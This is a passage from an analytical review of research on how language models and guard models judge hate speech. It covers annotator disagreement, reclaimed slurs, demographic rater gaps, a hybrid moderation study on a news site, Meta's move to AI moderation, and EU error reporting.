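The gap varied with the question. Relative to their own general thresholds, all nine models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but mostly less ready than expected to say that it dehumanised people, called for violence or supported genocide. After reading the models' answers, Sachdeva and Boudol concluded that models take the severe questions more literally than people do but apply the label "hate speech" more broadly. This may help explain why prompted models raise so many false alarms when a researcher asks them only whether a post is hate.

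All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted, and most had higher thresholds than predicted for comments about gay people. The thresholds also depended partly on the order of the questions in the prompt. When the survey started with genocide and ended with sentiment, four of the less capable models became clearly less likely to choose the more hateful answer. The largest change, in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, would lower a 50% chance of choosing it to 35%.

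### Can models predict how people will split?

A moderator could still be useful on contested posts if it identified them as contested. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, gave models the original annotation guidelines and asked them to estimate the share of annotators who would choose a label. One of the five datasets was a hate speech corpus from the social network Gab, and the others covered emotions in Reddit comments and preferences between chatbot replies.

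The study scored the estimates in two ways. The first score is the correlation between the variance of the annotators' answers and the variance implied by the model's estimate. If a share $p$ of annotators call a post hateful, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split. This score measures how well the model identifies contested posts, but it does not penalize a model for predicting 20% when the true share is 80%, because both have a variance of 0.16. The second score, the average distance between the predicted and true shares, would penalize that error.

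Asking a model for a percentage worked much better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers, giving the better correlation in 95% of comparisons. One likely reason is that when a model strongly favours one label, it gives that label every time, which looks like a prediction that every annotator would agree.

Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers. On a random sample of texts, the reasoning models' percentages were closer to the human ones in 62% of comparisons. On texts where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority, they were closer in only 18%. The researchers conclude that this kind of training makes models worse at predicting disagreement. Ordinary chat models did better when they reasoned step by step before answering, so reasoning itself doesn't seem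 to be the problem.

The test on disputed texts favors models that give percentages near 50%, however. The human share in that set always lies between 33% and 67%, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 17 percentage points, while one that answered "95%" would be off by at least 28. The reasoning models' results are consistent with their simply giving more extreme percentages, which helps on the many texts where people agree and hurts on the rest. This still matters to a platform that wants to send contested posts to human reviewers, because the model would seem overconfident on those posts. The study tested DeepSeek-R1 and related models from early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

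On the Gab posts, adding five labelled examples to the prompt improved both scores in 80% of comparisons. The same technique worsened predictions of chatbot preferences, so developers would need to test it on their own task.

#### Asking the model to be somebody else

Another approach is to have a model answer as a member of a particular group. In 2024, Movva and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4 could predict which DICES conversations Black, Asian or Latino raters would judge differently from white raters. Its predictions had a correlation near zero with the real differences. Newer studies have had mixed results at best. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), giving a Qwen model the annotator's LGBTQ status raised its agreement on toxicity from a kappa of 0.157 to 0.246, which is still low. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) found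 that models with personas have biases, but these differ significantly from those of human annotators.

Piot and Parapar compared pairs of annotator groups in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Men's and women's majority labels agreed with a kappa of 0.65, and those of liberals and conservatives with a kappa of 0.81. Personas of one model, Mistral's Nemo, had kappas similar to the human groups' on gender, race, religion and sexuality, but only 0.33 on ideology. Llama 3.1's Christian and atheist personas agreed no more than chance. Even Nemo's result is weak evidence that it reproduces the groups' views, since two personas can disagree as often as two human groups do but about different comments.

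The human figures are also uncertain, because most comments in the corpus have few votes. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) counted 7,082 votes on 3,000 of the comments, an average of 2.4 per comment, with 379 ties. The "majority" of women on a comment is therefore often one woman. If her answer differs from one man's, the difference may reflect the two individuals as well as their genders. To separate these effects, a study would also have to compare women with other women.

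#### Models that take sides

A model's role also affects whether it shows uncertainty. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models about 900 divisive questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas and social customs. When the models answered the questions directly, they often stayed neutral. When they judged two opposing answers or debated the issue, they usually took a side, even though the judges could declare a tie.

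None of the questions came from a hate speech dataset, and the judges were supposed to assess the quality of the answers, so a judge may have preferred the better-written argument without favouring its conclusion. The finding more relevant to moderation comes from the preliminary tests, where GPT-4o rarely stayed neutral unless the prompt listed neutrality as an option. Most guard models can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", so their verdicts on a contested post will look the same as those on a clear one unless the developer also reads the scores.

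### Who is missing from the rater pool

Predicting annotators' answers is useful only if they are the right people to ask. Chen and Lee (2026) studied this question in *Whose Judgments Count?*, using 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The raters were 16,221 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They scored each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4 and then said whether a site should allow it, remove it or decide by context.

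The study compares people who rated the same comments and estimates that women would remove 33% of them and men 30%. The figure was 39% for Asian raters, 35% for Black raters and 33% for Hispanic raters, all higher than for white raters. Lesbian, gay and bisexual raters would remove 33%, compared with 31% for other raters. Women did not find the comments more toxic than men did, and Asian raters did not find them more toxic than white raters did, but both groups were more likely to want them removed. A dataset that records only toxicity would not show this difference.

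These gaps are small, so Chen and Lee ran simulations to see whether they would matter in practice. In each run, they drew a team of 20 moderators with a chosen demographic mix. For each comment rated by at least one team member, they used one such member's recorded answer to decide whether it stayed up. They then measured how much the removals lowered average toxicity, according to each group's own ratings. For example, if women's average rating fell from 1.5 to 1.2, the reduction for women would be 20%.

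When the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that matched the US population produced a reduction of 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. A team that matched the age, education and gender mix of Reddit's volunteer moderators, who are mostly men, produced a reduction of 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

Matching the population did not produce equal results across groups. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group under all four realistic teams, between 10.6% and 13.5%. LGB users had reductions of 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for other users, and caught up only when LGB people made up about 40% of the team. Majority voting made this worse, because a minority whose standards differ from everyone else's will usually lose a vote, even on a representative panel. When five moderators voted on each comment,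 LGB people had to make up about 70% of the team, and Black people about 60%, before their groups were as well protected as non-LGB and white users.

The simulation may exaggerate how much people protect their own group. Each comment had only about five raters, so some may have had just one rating from an LGB person. If that person was also the simulated moderator, they supplied both the decision to remove the comment and the score that counted as LGB users' view of it. The two would tend to match even if LGB people had the same standards as everyone else. The versions with several votes show the same direction of effect and depend much less on this overlap, because a statistical model filled in most of the decisions. The direction is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

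The raters were also not trained moderators, and the dataset deliberately includes many comments that people disagree about. Chen and Lee left out nonbinary respondents, about 1% of the sample, because there were too few to simulate. A developer who trains a guard on similar data would face the same problem, since a random sample of raters includes very few members of a small group.

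## How members of targeted groups judge reclaimed slurs

Some researchers recruit annotators from targeted groups so that small groups have enough raters. This approach suits reclaimed slurs because outsiders may not know how group members use them.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has for many people. In insular reclamation, the word expresses camaraderie within the group but remains unacceptable outside it.

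A post might say that it was good to see so many of "them" at the bar last night, with a homophobic slur in place of "them". The post is affectionate if a gay man is writing about his friends, and probably a sneer if a hostile neighbour is writing about the customers. A filter usually receives only the words, which are the same in both cases. Knowing the writer's identity would not settle the intent either, since a gay man can use the same slur to insult another gay man. This is why the scores for positive sentences with slurs, and the false alarms in the audits of commercial services, were hard to interpret.

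### Judging each text twice

Chance and colleagues collected about 12,000 tweets containing a slur for Black people (the n-word), a slur for gay men (the f-word) or a sexist insult (the b-word). They added texts from existing datasets and chose 100 texts for each word, favouring those that a toxicity classifier had scored very high or very low. Annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities then answered seven questions about each text. Two of the questions were whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if the author belonged to the targeted group, and if the author did not.

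Twenty-one people completed the task. Nine judged the b-word, six the f-word and six the n-word, based on the label totals of 900 answers per question for the b-word and 600 for each of the others. One sentence in the paper swaps the numbers of people for the b-word and the f-word, but other passages match the totals.

| Word | Would report a group member | Would report an outsider | Alpha, group member | Alpha, outsider |
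|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 29% | 56% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| B-word | 41% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| N-word | 24% | 54% | 0.17 | −0.06 |

The assumed author made a large difference, but agreement was low under both assumptions. The paper's main alphas, which appear to be averages over all seven questions, are 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Annotators agreed most on whether a use was derogatory, but alpha was still only 0.19 to 0.33. On whether a use was reclaimed, alpha was 0.10 for the f-word, −0.03 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

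When outsiders used the n-word, two annotators picked at random would have disagreed about 53% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. This could happen if annotators applied different blanket rules. If three of the six would report every outsider who used the word and the other three would report none, every text would split them three to three, and alpha would be −0.20. A milder version of that pattern would fit the data, but confirming it would require each annotator's answers.

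### What made people want to report a text

Chance and colleagues trained a decision-tree model to predict the annotators' reporting decisions. The model most often used the writer's assumed group, whether the annotator considered the slur's use derogatory, and whether the writer had aimed it at themselves. How often the model used a feature does not show how much difference that feature made. The researchers conclude that assumed identity mattered more for the b-word and the f-word than for the n-word, yet the n-word has the largest gap in reporting rates, at 30 percentage points.

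A second analysis looked at when an annotator's decision changed depending on who wrote the text. For the f-word, the decision was 42 percentage points more likely to change when the annotator saw pride reclamation than when they saw no reclamation. For the n-word, it was 56 percentage points more likely to change for quotations than for discussions of identity. The paper says its results are not statistically significant, but its table marks many of these effects as significant. Either way, the exact sizes are unreliable because each of these words had six annotators.

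The seven interviews help explain the disagreement. Both people who discussed the b-word grew up hearing it as misogyny and encountered reclaimed uses later, through college, social media or friends. One said that some texts, without context, "could be nothing or hate speech". A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging mainly to gay men who are not trans. This complicates the study's design, because "in-group" can mean the LGBTQIA+ community or only the part of it that uses the word. Both people who discussed the n-word thought that only group members should use it, and one saw one spelling as a stronger sign of malice than the other.

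Some disagreements arose because a word had another meaning. In a few f-word texts it was British slang for a cigarette, and in at least one b-word text it meant a female dog. Some annotators also left answers blank when a text contained slurs for groups they did not belong to. Nearly 12% of the required answers for the b-word are missing.

### Whose judgements Perspective matched

Perspective gives a text the same score whoever wrote it. Chance and colleagues compared its identity attack score with the share of annotators who would report the text. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed the author was a group member and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. The gaps for the f-word were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), and for the b-word Perspective was slightly closer to the judgements about group members (0.18 against 0.22). In this comparison, support for the paper's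 claim that Perspective in effect scores texts as if outsiders wrote them therefore comes mostly from the n-word. In a second comparison, based on majority votes, Perspective matched the judgements about outsiders better for all three words.

The annotators were so evenly split about outsiders that most n-word texts had a reporting share near one half. The published alpha implies that a program that scored every text 0.54 would have had an average gap of at most 0.17, and probably close to 0.14. Perspective's small gap of 0.14 therefore doesn't show that it interpreted the texts correctly. It scored none of them below 0.40, so it would often have treated a Black author's ordinary speech as a likely attack.

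### Higher agreement with a written definition

The sample is small and unusual. Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through the researcher networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, and they don't claim that the annotators represent their communities. They gave no training and told people to answer from their own experience. In an experiment with hateful tweets, Röttger and colleagues found low agreement under similar instructions and much higher agreement with detailed guidelines, so this approach probably lowered the alphas.

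*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) used a written definition and found much higher agreement. The researchers turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and inserted eight LGBTQ+ slurs in turn. Two of six transgender or non-binary annotators judged each text, again under both assumptions about the author. Cohen's kappa was 0.80 when the author was assumed to be a group member and 0.60 when the author was assumed to be an outsider. The researchers also dropped 88 texts on which the two annotators gave opposite answers, but they don't specify whether they did so before calculating agreement.

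The annotators considered 15.5% of the texts harmful if a group member wrote them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider did. Much of this gap comes from the definition of harm, because nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, apply only to outsiders. The result shows that people can apply a rule about authors consistently, but not how much the author would matter to them without that rule.

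Dorn and colleagues tested five systems that are now old. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 80% of texts that were harmless coming from a group member. Stating the writer's group and adding four worked examples cut that to about 37%. For Llama 2, the false alarm rate fell from about 70% to 21%, but the model also missed more of the harmful texts.

The paper is more pessimistic than these figures warrant. It concludes that the models did not make effective use of clues in the text, such as the writer saying "us", because precision was lowest on the 464 texts with clear signs that the writer belonged to the group. But the recall figures imply that only 15 of those texts were harmful, so most flags were bound to be wrong. GPT-3.5's false alarm rate on them was about 60%, well below its rate on the whole dataset. The clues seem to have influenced the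 models' judgments, but not enough.

### African American English

Earlier work on dialect raised the same question about missing information. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that crowd workers had labelled tweets in African American English offensive far more often than other tweets. A classifier trained on one set of these labels misclassified 46% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar bias with all five datasets they tested in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*.

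Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on the annotators, using 1,351 tweets. Workers given no information about the author said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend somebody. The figure fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that context changes the labels, but it can't establish which labels are right because it had no separate labels from speakers of the dialect.

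These studies predate guard models, and researchers soon proposed remedies. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to ignore signs of dialect, which substantially reduced false alarms on African American English with little loss of performance elsewhere. But in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) still found bias against expressions from the dialect in most of the available tools tested.

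### Newer tests on reclaimed language

Chance and Chang ran eight newer systems, including Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and GPT-4o, on the same 300 texts. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority labels (Cohen's kappa) was between −0.10 and 0.30, and was lowest for the n-word. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities.

Two features of the labels weaken that conclusion. Annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group when they decided whether a use was reclaimed, but the guard models received no such instruction. A guard that treated an unknown author as a possible outsider would therefore score lower. The annotators also agreed no better than chance on reclaimed uses of the n-word, so a majority vote among six of them is a very noisy target. Systems did best on the b-word, where the annotators agreed most.

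Some errors are still hard to excuse. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so its verdicts barely distinguished between the two. This may be partly because it was designed to check requests to chatbots.

ShieldGemma's F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when a sentence was added to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The gain came mostly from general leniency, since average violation scores for texts containing the n-word fell almost as much for derogatory uses (0.13) as for reclaimed ones (0.15). About 59% of the texts were labeled reclaimed, so labeling every text reclaimed would have given an F1 of 0.74.

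*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, a competition in which 19 teams had to decide whether LGBTQ+ terms in social media posts were reclaimed. Five people labelled each of the 4,983 posts, and the organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+.

| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Alpha | Best macro F1 |
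|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

As with the three English words, the systems did best where people agreed most. The words in the Italian posts were also better clues to whether a slur was reclaimed. Three forms of one slur appeared 61 times in the test posts and were always reclaimed, while "trans" was almost never reclaimed. *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) reports strong results from a simple model that counts words and letter sequences. The 0.90 score is therefore weak evidence that a system can recognise a writer's intent.

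A system built on Claude Haiku 4.5 won the English part with a score of 0.64, not far above the 0.48 that a program would get by never answering "reclaimed". The competition did not test whether guard models would flag the posts.

The organisers expected authors' profile biographies to help, and supplied them for Italian and Spanish. More than half of the systems that used the biographies did worse with them than without, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Many biographies contained only a city or a hobby. One team trained a model to infer whether an author was LGBTQ+, and it scored below the organisers' baseline in both languages.

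### Should group members set the standard?

One reason to rely on group members is their knowledge. Chance and colleagues' annotators could recognise slang and quotations that Perspective scored as attacks, including a paraphrased lyric by the rapper Noname. Outsiders' prejudice can also affect their ratings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic.

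The main difficulty is that members of a targeted group disagree with each other, and not only in small annotation studies. Boicel (2024) notes in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* that an Asian American band, The Slants, won the right to register a slur as its trademark in the US Supreme Court, although many Asian American organisations objected. Chance and colleagues conclude that annotators from the group are necessary but cannot produce reliable labels on their own.

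Neither Chance and colleagues nor Dorn and colleagues had outsiders label the same texts, so the studies don't show that outsiders judge reclaimed slurs as well as group members do. Outsiders might have agreed with each other more often, or agreed on the wrong answer. The contrast between the two studies suggests that group members would be more useful writing the rule before anyone applies it. They would still have to resolve their disagreements about the rule, and a majority could override a smaller subgroup, as in Chen and Lee's simulations of moderator teams.

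A rule that depends on the author also needs information that the filter lacks. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because it would support surveillance, and the MultiPRIDE results suggest that it might not even work. A platform therefore has to choose a rule for unknown authors, and the best choice depends partly on who writes the posts. If group members write a share $q$ of the posts containing the n-word, the reporting rates in the first table imply that the average share of annotators who want a post reported is

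$$0.543 - 0.301q$$

This falls below one half once group members write more than about 14% of the posts. The threshold is about 23% for the f-word and 40% for the b-word. These are averages over a small, deliberately chosen set of texts, and annotators would report some of those texts no matter who wrote them, so the averages don't justify allowing every post that contains one of the words.

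## Moderation as it works on real platforms

A platform can publish a post and check it afterwards, hold it until a person has read it, or let the writer appeal. These steps affect the practical consequences of a disagreement between an AI system and a person. But platforms publish little about them, so the evidence is much more limited than for labelled datasets. The most direct recent comparison covers only ten comments.

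### Ten comments on a news site

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared three sets of decisions on comments from the US news portal AOL. OpenWeb, the company whose software runs the comment sections, supplied its AI system's first decision on each comment and the final decision of one of its paid moderators. OpenWeb also emailed registered users to ask whether each comment should stay on the site, and 863 people gave 8,588 answers. They saw only the comment's text, without the thread or the article.

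All ten comments were uncivil, with two from each of five categories, including doxxing (publishing somebody's private details). Users would have published 66% of the comments. The AI system published seven of the ten, and the moderators published five.

Barnoy reports agreement only for the whole set, but it can be calculated for each category from the votes on individual comments. The last column gives the chance that two randomly chosen users would agree.

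| Category | Users who would publish | Users and AI agree | Users and moderators agree | Two users agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing | 84% | 84% | 57% | 74% |
| Violence | 66% | 66% | 66% | 60% |
| Personal attacks | 70% | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| Sexual explicitness | 56% | 56% | 39% | 53% |
| Hate speech | 54% | 54% | 46% | 51% |
| All ten comments | 66% | 65% | 54% | 60% |

Hate speech was the only category where the AI and the moderators disagreed on both comments. The AI published one that a moderator blocked, and held one that a moderator approved. Among users, 58% favoured publishing the first comment and 50.3% the second. No decision on either comment could have pleased much more than half of them, so the low agreement is not evidence that the AI misread either comment.

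Barnoy concludes that users were closer to the AI than to the professional moderators. Of the users, 523 were closer to the AI, 118 were closer to the moderators, and 222 agreed equally with both. However, the whole gap comes from the four comments on which the AI and the moderators differed, and one doxxing comment accounts for more than half of it. The AI published that comment, a moderator blocked it, and 78% of users would have left it up. The confidence interval for the gap is narrow, at 9 to 11 percentage points, but it only reflects uncertainty about which users took part, and a different set of ten comments could easily have given a different result.

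Matching the users as often as the AI did also took no skill, since a program that published all ten comments would have agreed with them 66.1% of the time, slightly more than the AI's 64.7%. Siding with the majority of users on every comment would have raised agreement only to 67.0%.

The moderators agreed with users less often than users agreed with each other. The moderators were applying OpenWeb's rules while the users were giving their own opinions, so the lower agreement doesn't mean the moderators were wrong. Only one moderator judged each comment, so there is no way to tell how many of the five blocks a second moderator would have repeated.

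### Holding a comment and blocking it

The AI and the moderators were also making different kinds of decisions. When the AI chose to publish a comment, it appeared at once and a moderator checked it afterwards. When the AI held a comment, it stayed hidden until a moderator approved it. Holding an acceptable comment therefore delayed its publication, whereas a moderator's block was final.

It makes sense to hold some comments that nobody should block. Suppose that leaving a violation on the site until a moderator arrives is four times as bad as delaying an acceptable comment. If $p$ is the chance that a comment is a violation, holding it is the better choice when

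$$4p > 1 - p$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 0.2. A comment with a 30% chance of being a violation should then be held, even though a moderator will approve it seven times out of ten. Counting those seven approvals as the AI's false alarms would be a mistake, because the AI never decided that the comments broke a rule.

The AI held three comments and the moderators blocked five, whereas on this reasoning the AI should have held more than the moderators blocked. Three of the five blocked comments were on the site until a moderator removed them, and Barnoy doesn't report how long they stayed up. The AI was therefore fairly lenient, even though holding a comment is a milder step than blocking it.

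The difference also complicates the comparison with users, because they could only choose to leave a comment up or remove it. Removal is much closer to a moderator's block than to a hold. Some users who voted to keep a comment might have been happy for a moderator to read it first.

The study can't show how OpenWeb's AI performs alone. It includes only comments that a moderator also judged, so anything the system filtered out before human review is missing. The system also combines several signals, including scores from Perspective API, which it will lose when Jigsaw shuts that service down. OpenWeb ran the survey and covered some research expenses, though Barnoy analysed the data independently.

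### Why users left comments up

Users gave a reason for 98% of their decisions, mostly by picking from a list. When they decided to publish a comment, they said it was not toxic in 38.2% of cases, and toxic but not enough to justify removal in another 34.8%. They cited free speech in 7.8% of cases and a lack of context in 1.5%.

The second of these reasons, which accounts for about 1,980 of the 8,588 decisions, matters for how researchers collect labels. Adding the 2,910 decisions to remove a comment gives roughly 4,890, so users found fault with a comment in about 57% of decisions but wanted it removed in only 34%. Researchers would probably have recorded far more violations by asking the same people whether the comments were toxic than by asking whether to delete them. A filter trained on the toxicity labels would then remove many comments that its own annotators would have kept.

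When users wanted a comment removed, 84.4% of their reasons were one of the five category names, but only 60.7% of those answers matched the category the study had assigned. People can therefore agree that a comment should be removed without agreeing on which rule it breaks. Age, gender, education, ethnicity and activity on the site explained at most 3% of the variation in whether a user sided more with the AI or with the moderators.

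### Meta's newer AI systems

Every comment in Barnoy's study eventually reached a human moderator, but Meta is reducing the work its human reviewers do. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems on Facebook and Instagram over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People will still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

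*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. They were supposed to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

Meta announced that, in tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The other results it announced concerned scams, impersonation and stolen accounts. None concerned hate speech, insults or protest, where people disagree much more about the right answer.

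Meta has since claimed more broadly that its systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations, in a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Meta was responding to employees who had told the Guardian, in an article published on 25 November 2026, that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove acceptable posts. The employees also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds.

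Neither side has published evidence that an outsider could check. Meta's percentages come from its own tests, and it has released neither the data nor the error rates behind them. The employees are unnamed and gave no counts. They can see cases that outsiders can't, but staff who deal with complaints mostly see the failures. People whose colleagues have just lost their jobs to a system may also judge it harshly. The Financial Times had reported similar complaints months earlier, including that Meta had too few measures of performance. That makes the employees' account more credible, unless both newspapers spoke to the same people.

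bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds some numbers from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase is large, but the counts don't separate AI decisions from human ones or wrongful takedowns from justified ones. More people may also have started reporting to the group.

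Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 900 posts and wrongly remove 100. If the AI finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes, it would correctly remove 990 posts and wrongly remove 87. The share of removals that are wrong would fall from 10% to about 8%. But if the AI is so cheap that Meta has it review three times as many similar posts, it would wrongly remove 261, and users would see many more mistakes than before.

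Moderation can also get worse in one area while the average improves. If four fifths of the human reviewers' mistakes concerned scams and one fifth concerned hate speech, the AI could make 25% fewer mistakes on scams and 35% more on hate speech, and total mistakes would still fall by 13%. Accuracy could likewise fall in some languages even if overall accuracy rose. Meta reports that its systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in each language.

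To make the 13% figure checkable, Meta would have to publish at least:

- how many posts it tested, in which languages and policy areas, and whether it drew them from everything people post or only from posts that something had already flagged
- wrongful removals and misses as separate figures, for the AI and for human reviewers on the same posts
- who decided the correct answer for each post, how often those people agreed, and whether they knew which verdict was the AI's
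- how many posts the AI now handles, and how often appeals reverse its decisions

Outside reviewers would also need to see a sample of the posts, because they can't tell from a table of percentages whether the "correct" answers were reasonable.

### Who decides what a mistake is

Meta compares an AI system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using the system, according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). If the 13% figure comes from this kind of test, a mistake is a decision those reviewers would not have made. Such a test is a sensible way to check whether a system follows Meta's policy, but it can't detect a problem with the policy itself. An AI that removed the "marg bar Khamenei" cartoon would have passed because Meta's guidance required the removal, although the Oversight Board later disagreed.

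Meta also trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's summary of the Financial Times report. A model trained on earlier reviewers' decisions and then tested against those of senior reviewers could make the same mistakes as the senior reviewers.

The reviewers' standards can also change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates prevalence, the share of content views that involve a violation. For adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, the estimate rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which affected how they labelled the samples. If that is right, these changes raised the measured rate by about half. A 13% difference between AI and people could easily be smaller than the effect of choosing different people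 as the standard. Meta now plans to use AI to measure prevalence as well, so later figures may not be comparable with these.

The same publication reports that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. With hundreds of billions of items, that could still mean a very large number of mistakes, up to 200 million if there were 200 billion items. Because the figure is a share of all content, it doesn't show what share of removals were wrong. That share could have been as high as a tenth if Meta removed 1% of all content, or half if it removed 0.2%.

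### Error rates and appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language, which could help test the employees' claim about languages other than English. Platforms must also report how many decisions they reversed after users complained.

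An error rate based on successful appeals can be far too low. Suppose a system removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal one in ten of the wrongful removals and the platform reverses 80% of those it reviews, it will record 8,000 reversals, which suggests an error rate of 0.8% when the real rate is 10%.

The number of reversals also depends on how easy it is to appeal. In the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*, Meta commits to making it easier for EU users to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions. If more people then appeal, reversals could increase without Meta's systems making more mistakes.

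Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. In cases where the Centre could review the content, it overturned about three quarters of the platforms' decisions. Hate speech seems to be one of the recurring problems. In May, Glismann's *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* ("Platforms are careless with hate speech and account bans", 2026) reported that the Centre had found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases.

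The three-quarters figure does not measure how often platforms are wrong, because people mostly pursue a dispute when they feel sure of their case, and the total includes scams, decisions to leave content up and decisions by human reviewers. A platform could have an appeals-based error rate of 0.8% and still lose most of the disputes that reach the Centre. To measure how often automated decisions are wrong, somebody would have to review a random sample of them, including those that nobody challenged.

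The largest platforms also publish yearly risk assessments, which outside auditors check. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has put the documents in a searchable library, which should make it easier to compare companies' claims from year to year. The Commission is still discussing the reporting system with platforms, most recently at a workshop on 2 December 2026.

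### The Oversight Board's work on language models

The Oversight Board may be able to check some of Meta's claims, because it has seen more of the new system than most outsiders. Its four co-chairs responded to Meta's plan within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in less widely used languages. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results to show how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

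The Oversight Board's first evaluation of language models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (July 2026), tested whether models from five companies would write flyers and poems criticising governments. It found that some were significantly less willing when the government was restrictive. This is weak evidence about moderation, because a model that won't write a critical poem may still leave one up when it acts as a moderator.

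In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, the Oversight Board announced a study of moderation that will draw on early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's system. The Board asked the public for evidence on questions including how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how to audit such systems. It had not published its report by early December. The access could let the Board see the error rates that Meta hasn't released, but readers can check its conclusions only if Meta allows it to publish the figures.

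CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, told the Board that coded language, emojis and jokes can make hateful posts look harmless. It is worried about hateful posts being missed, whereas Meta's employees mainly described false alarms. Both problems could result from the same weakness at reading context.

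## Tests of ways to make guard models usable as filters

Violations are common in most test sets but rare on most platforms, so a flag is less likely to be right on a platform than in a test. Suppose a service receives one million messages, 1% of them hateful, and its filter catches 80% of the hateful ones with a false alarm rate of 5%. The filter flags 8,000 of the 10,000 hateful messages and 49,500 of the 990,000 acceptable ones. Only 14% of its 57,500 flags are right. For half of them to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

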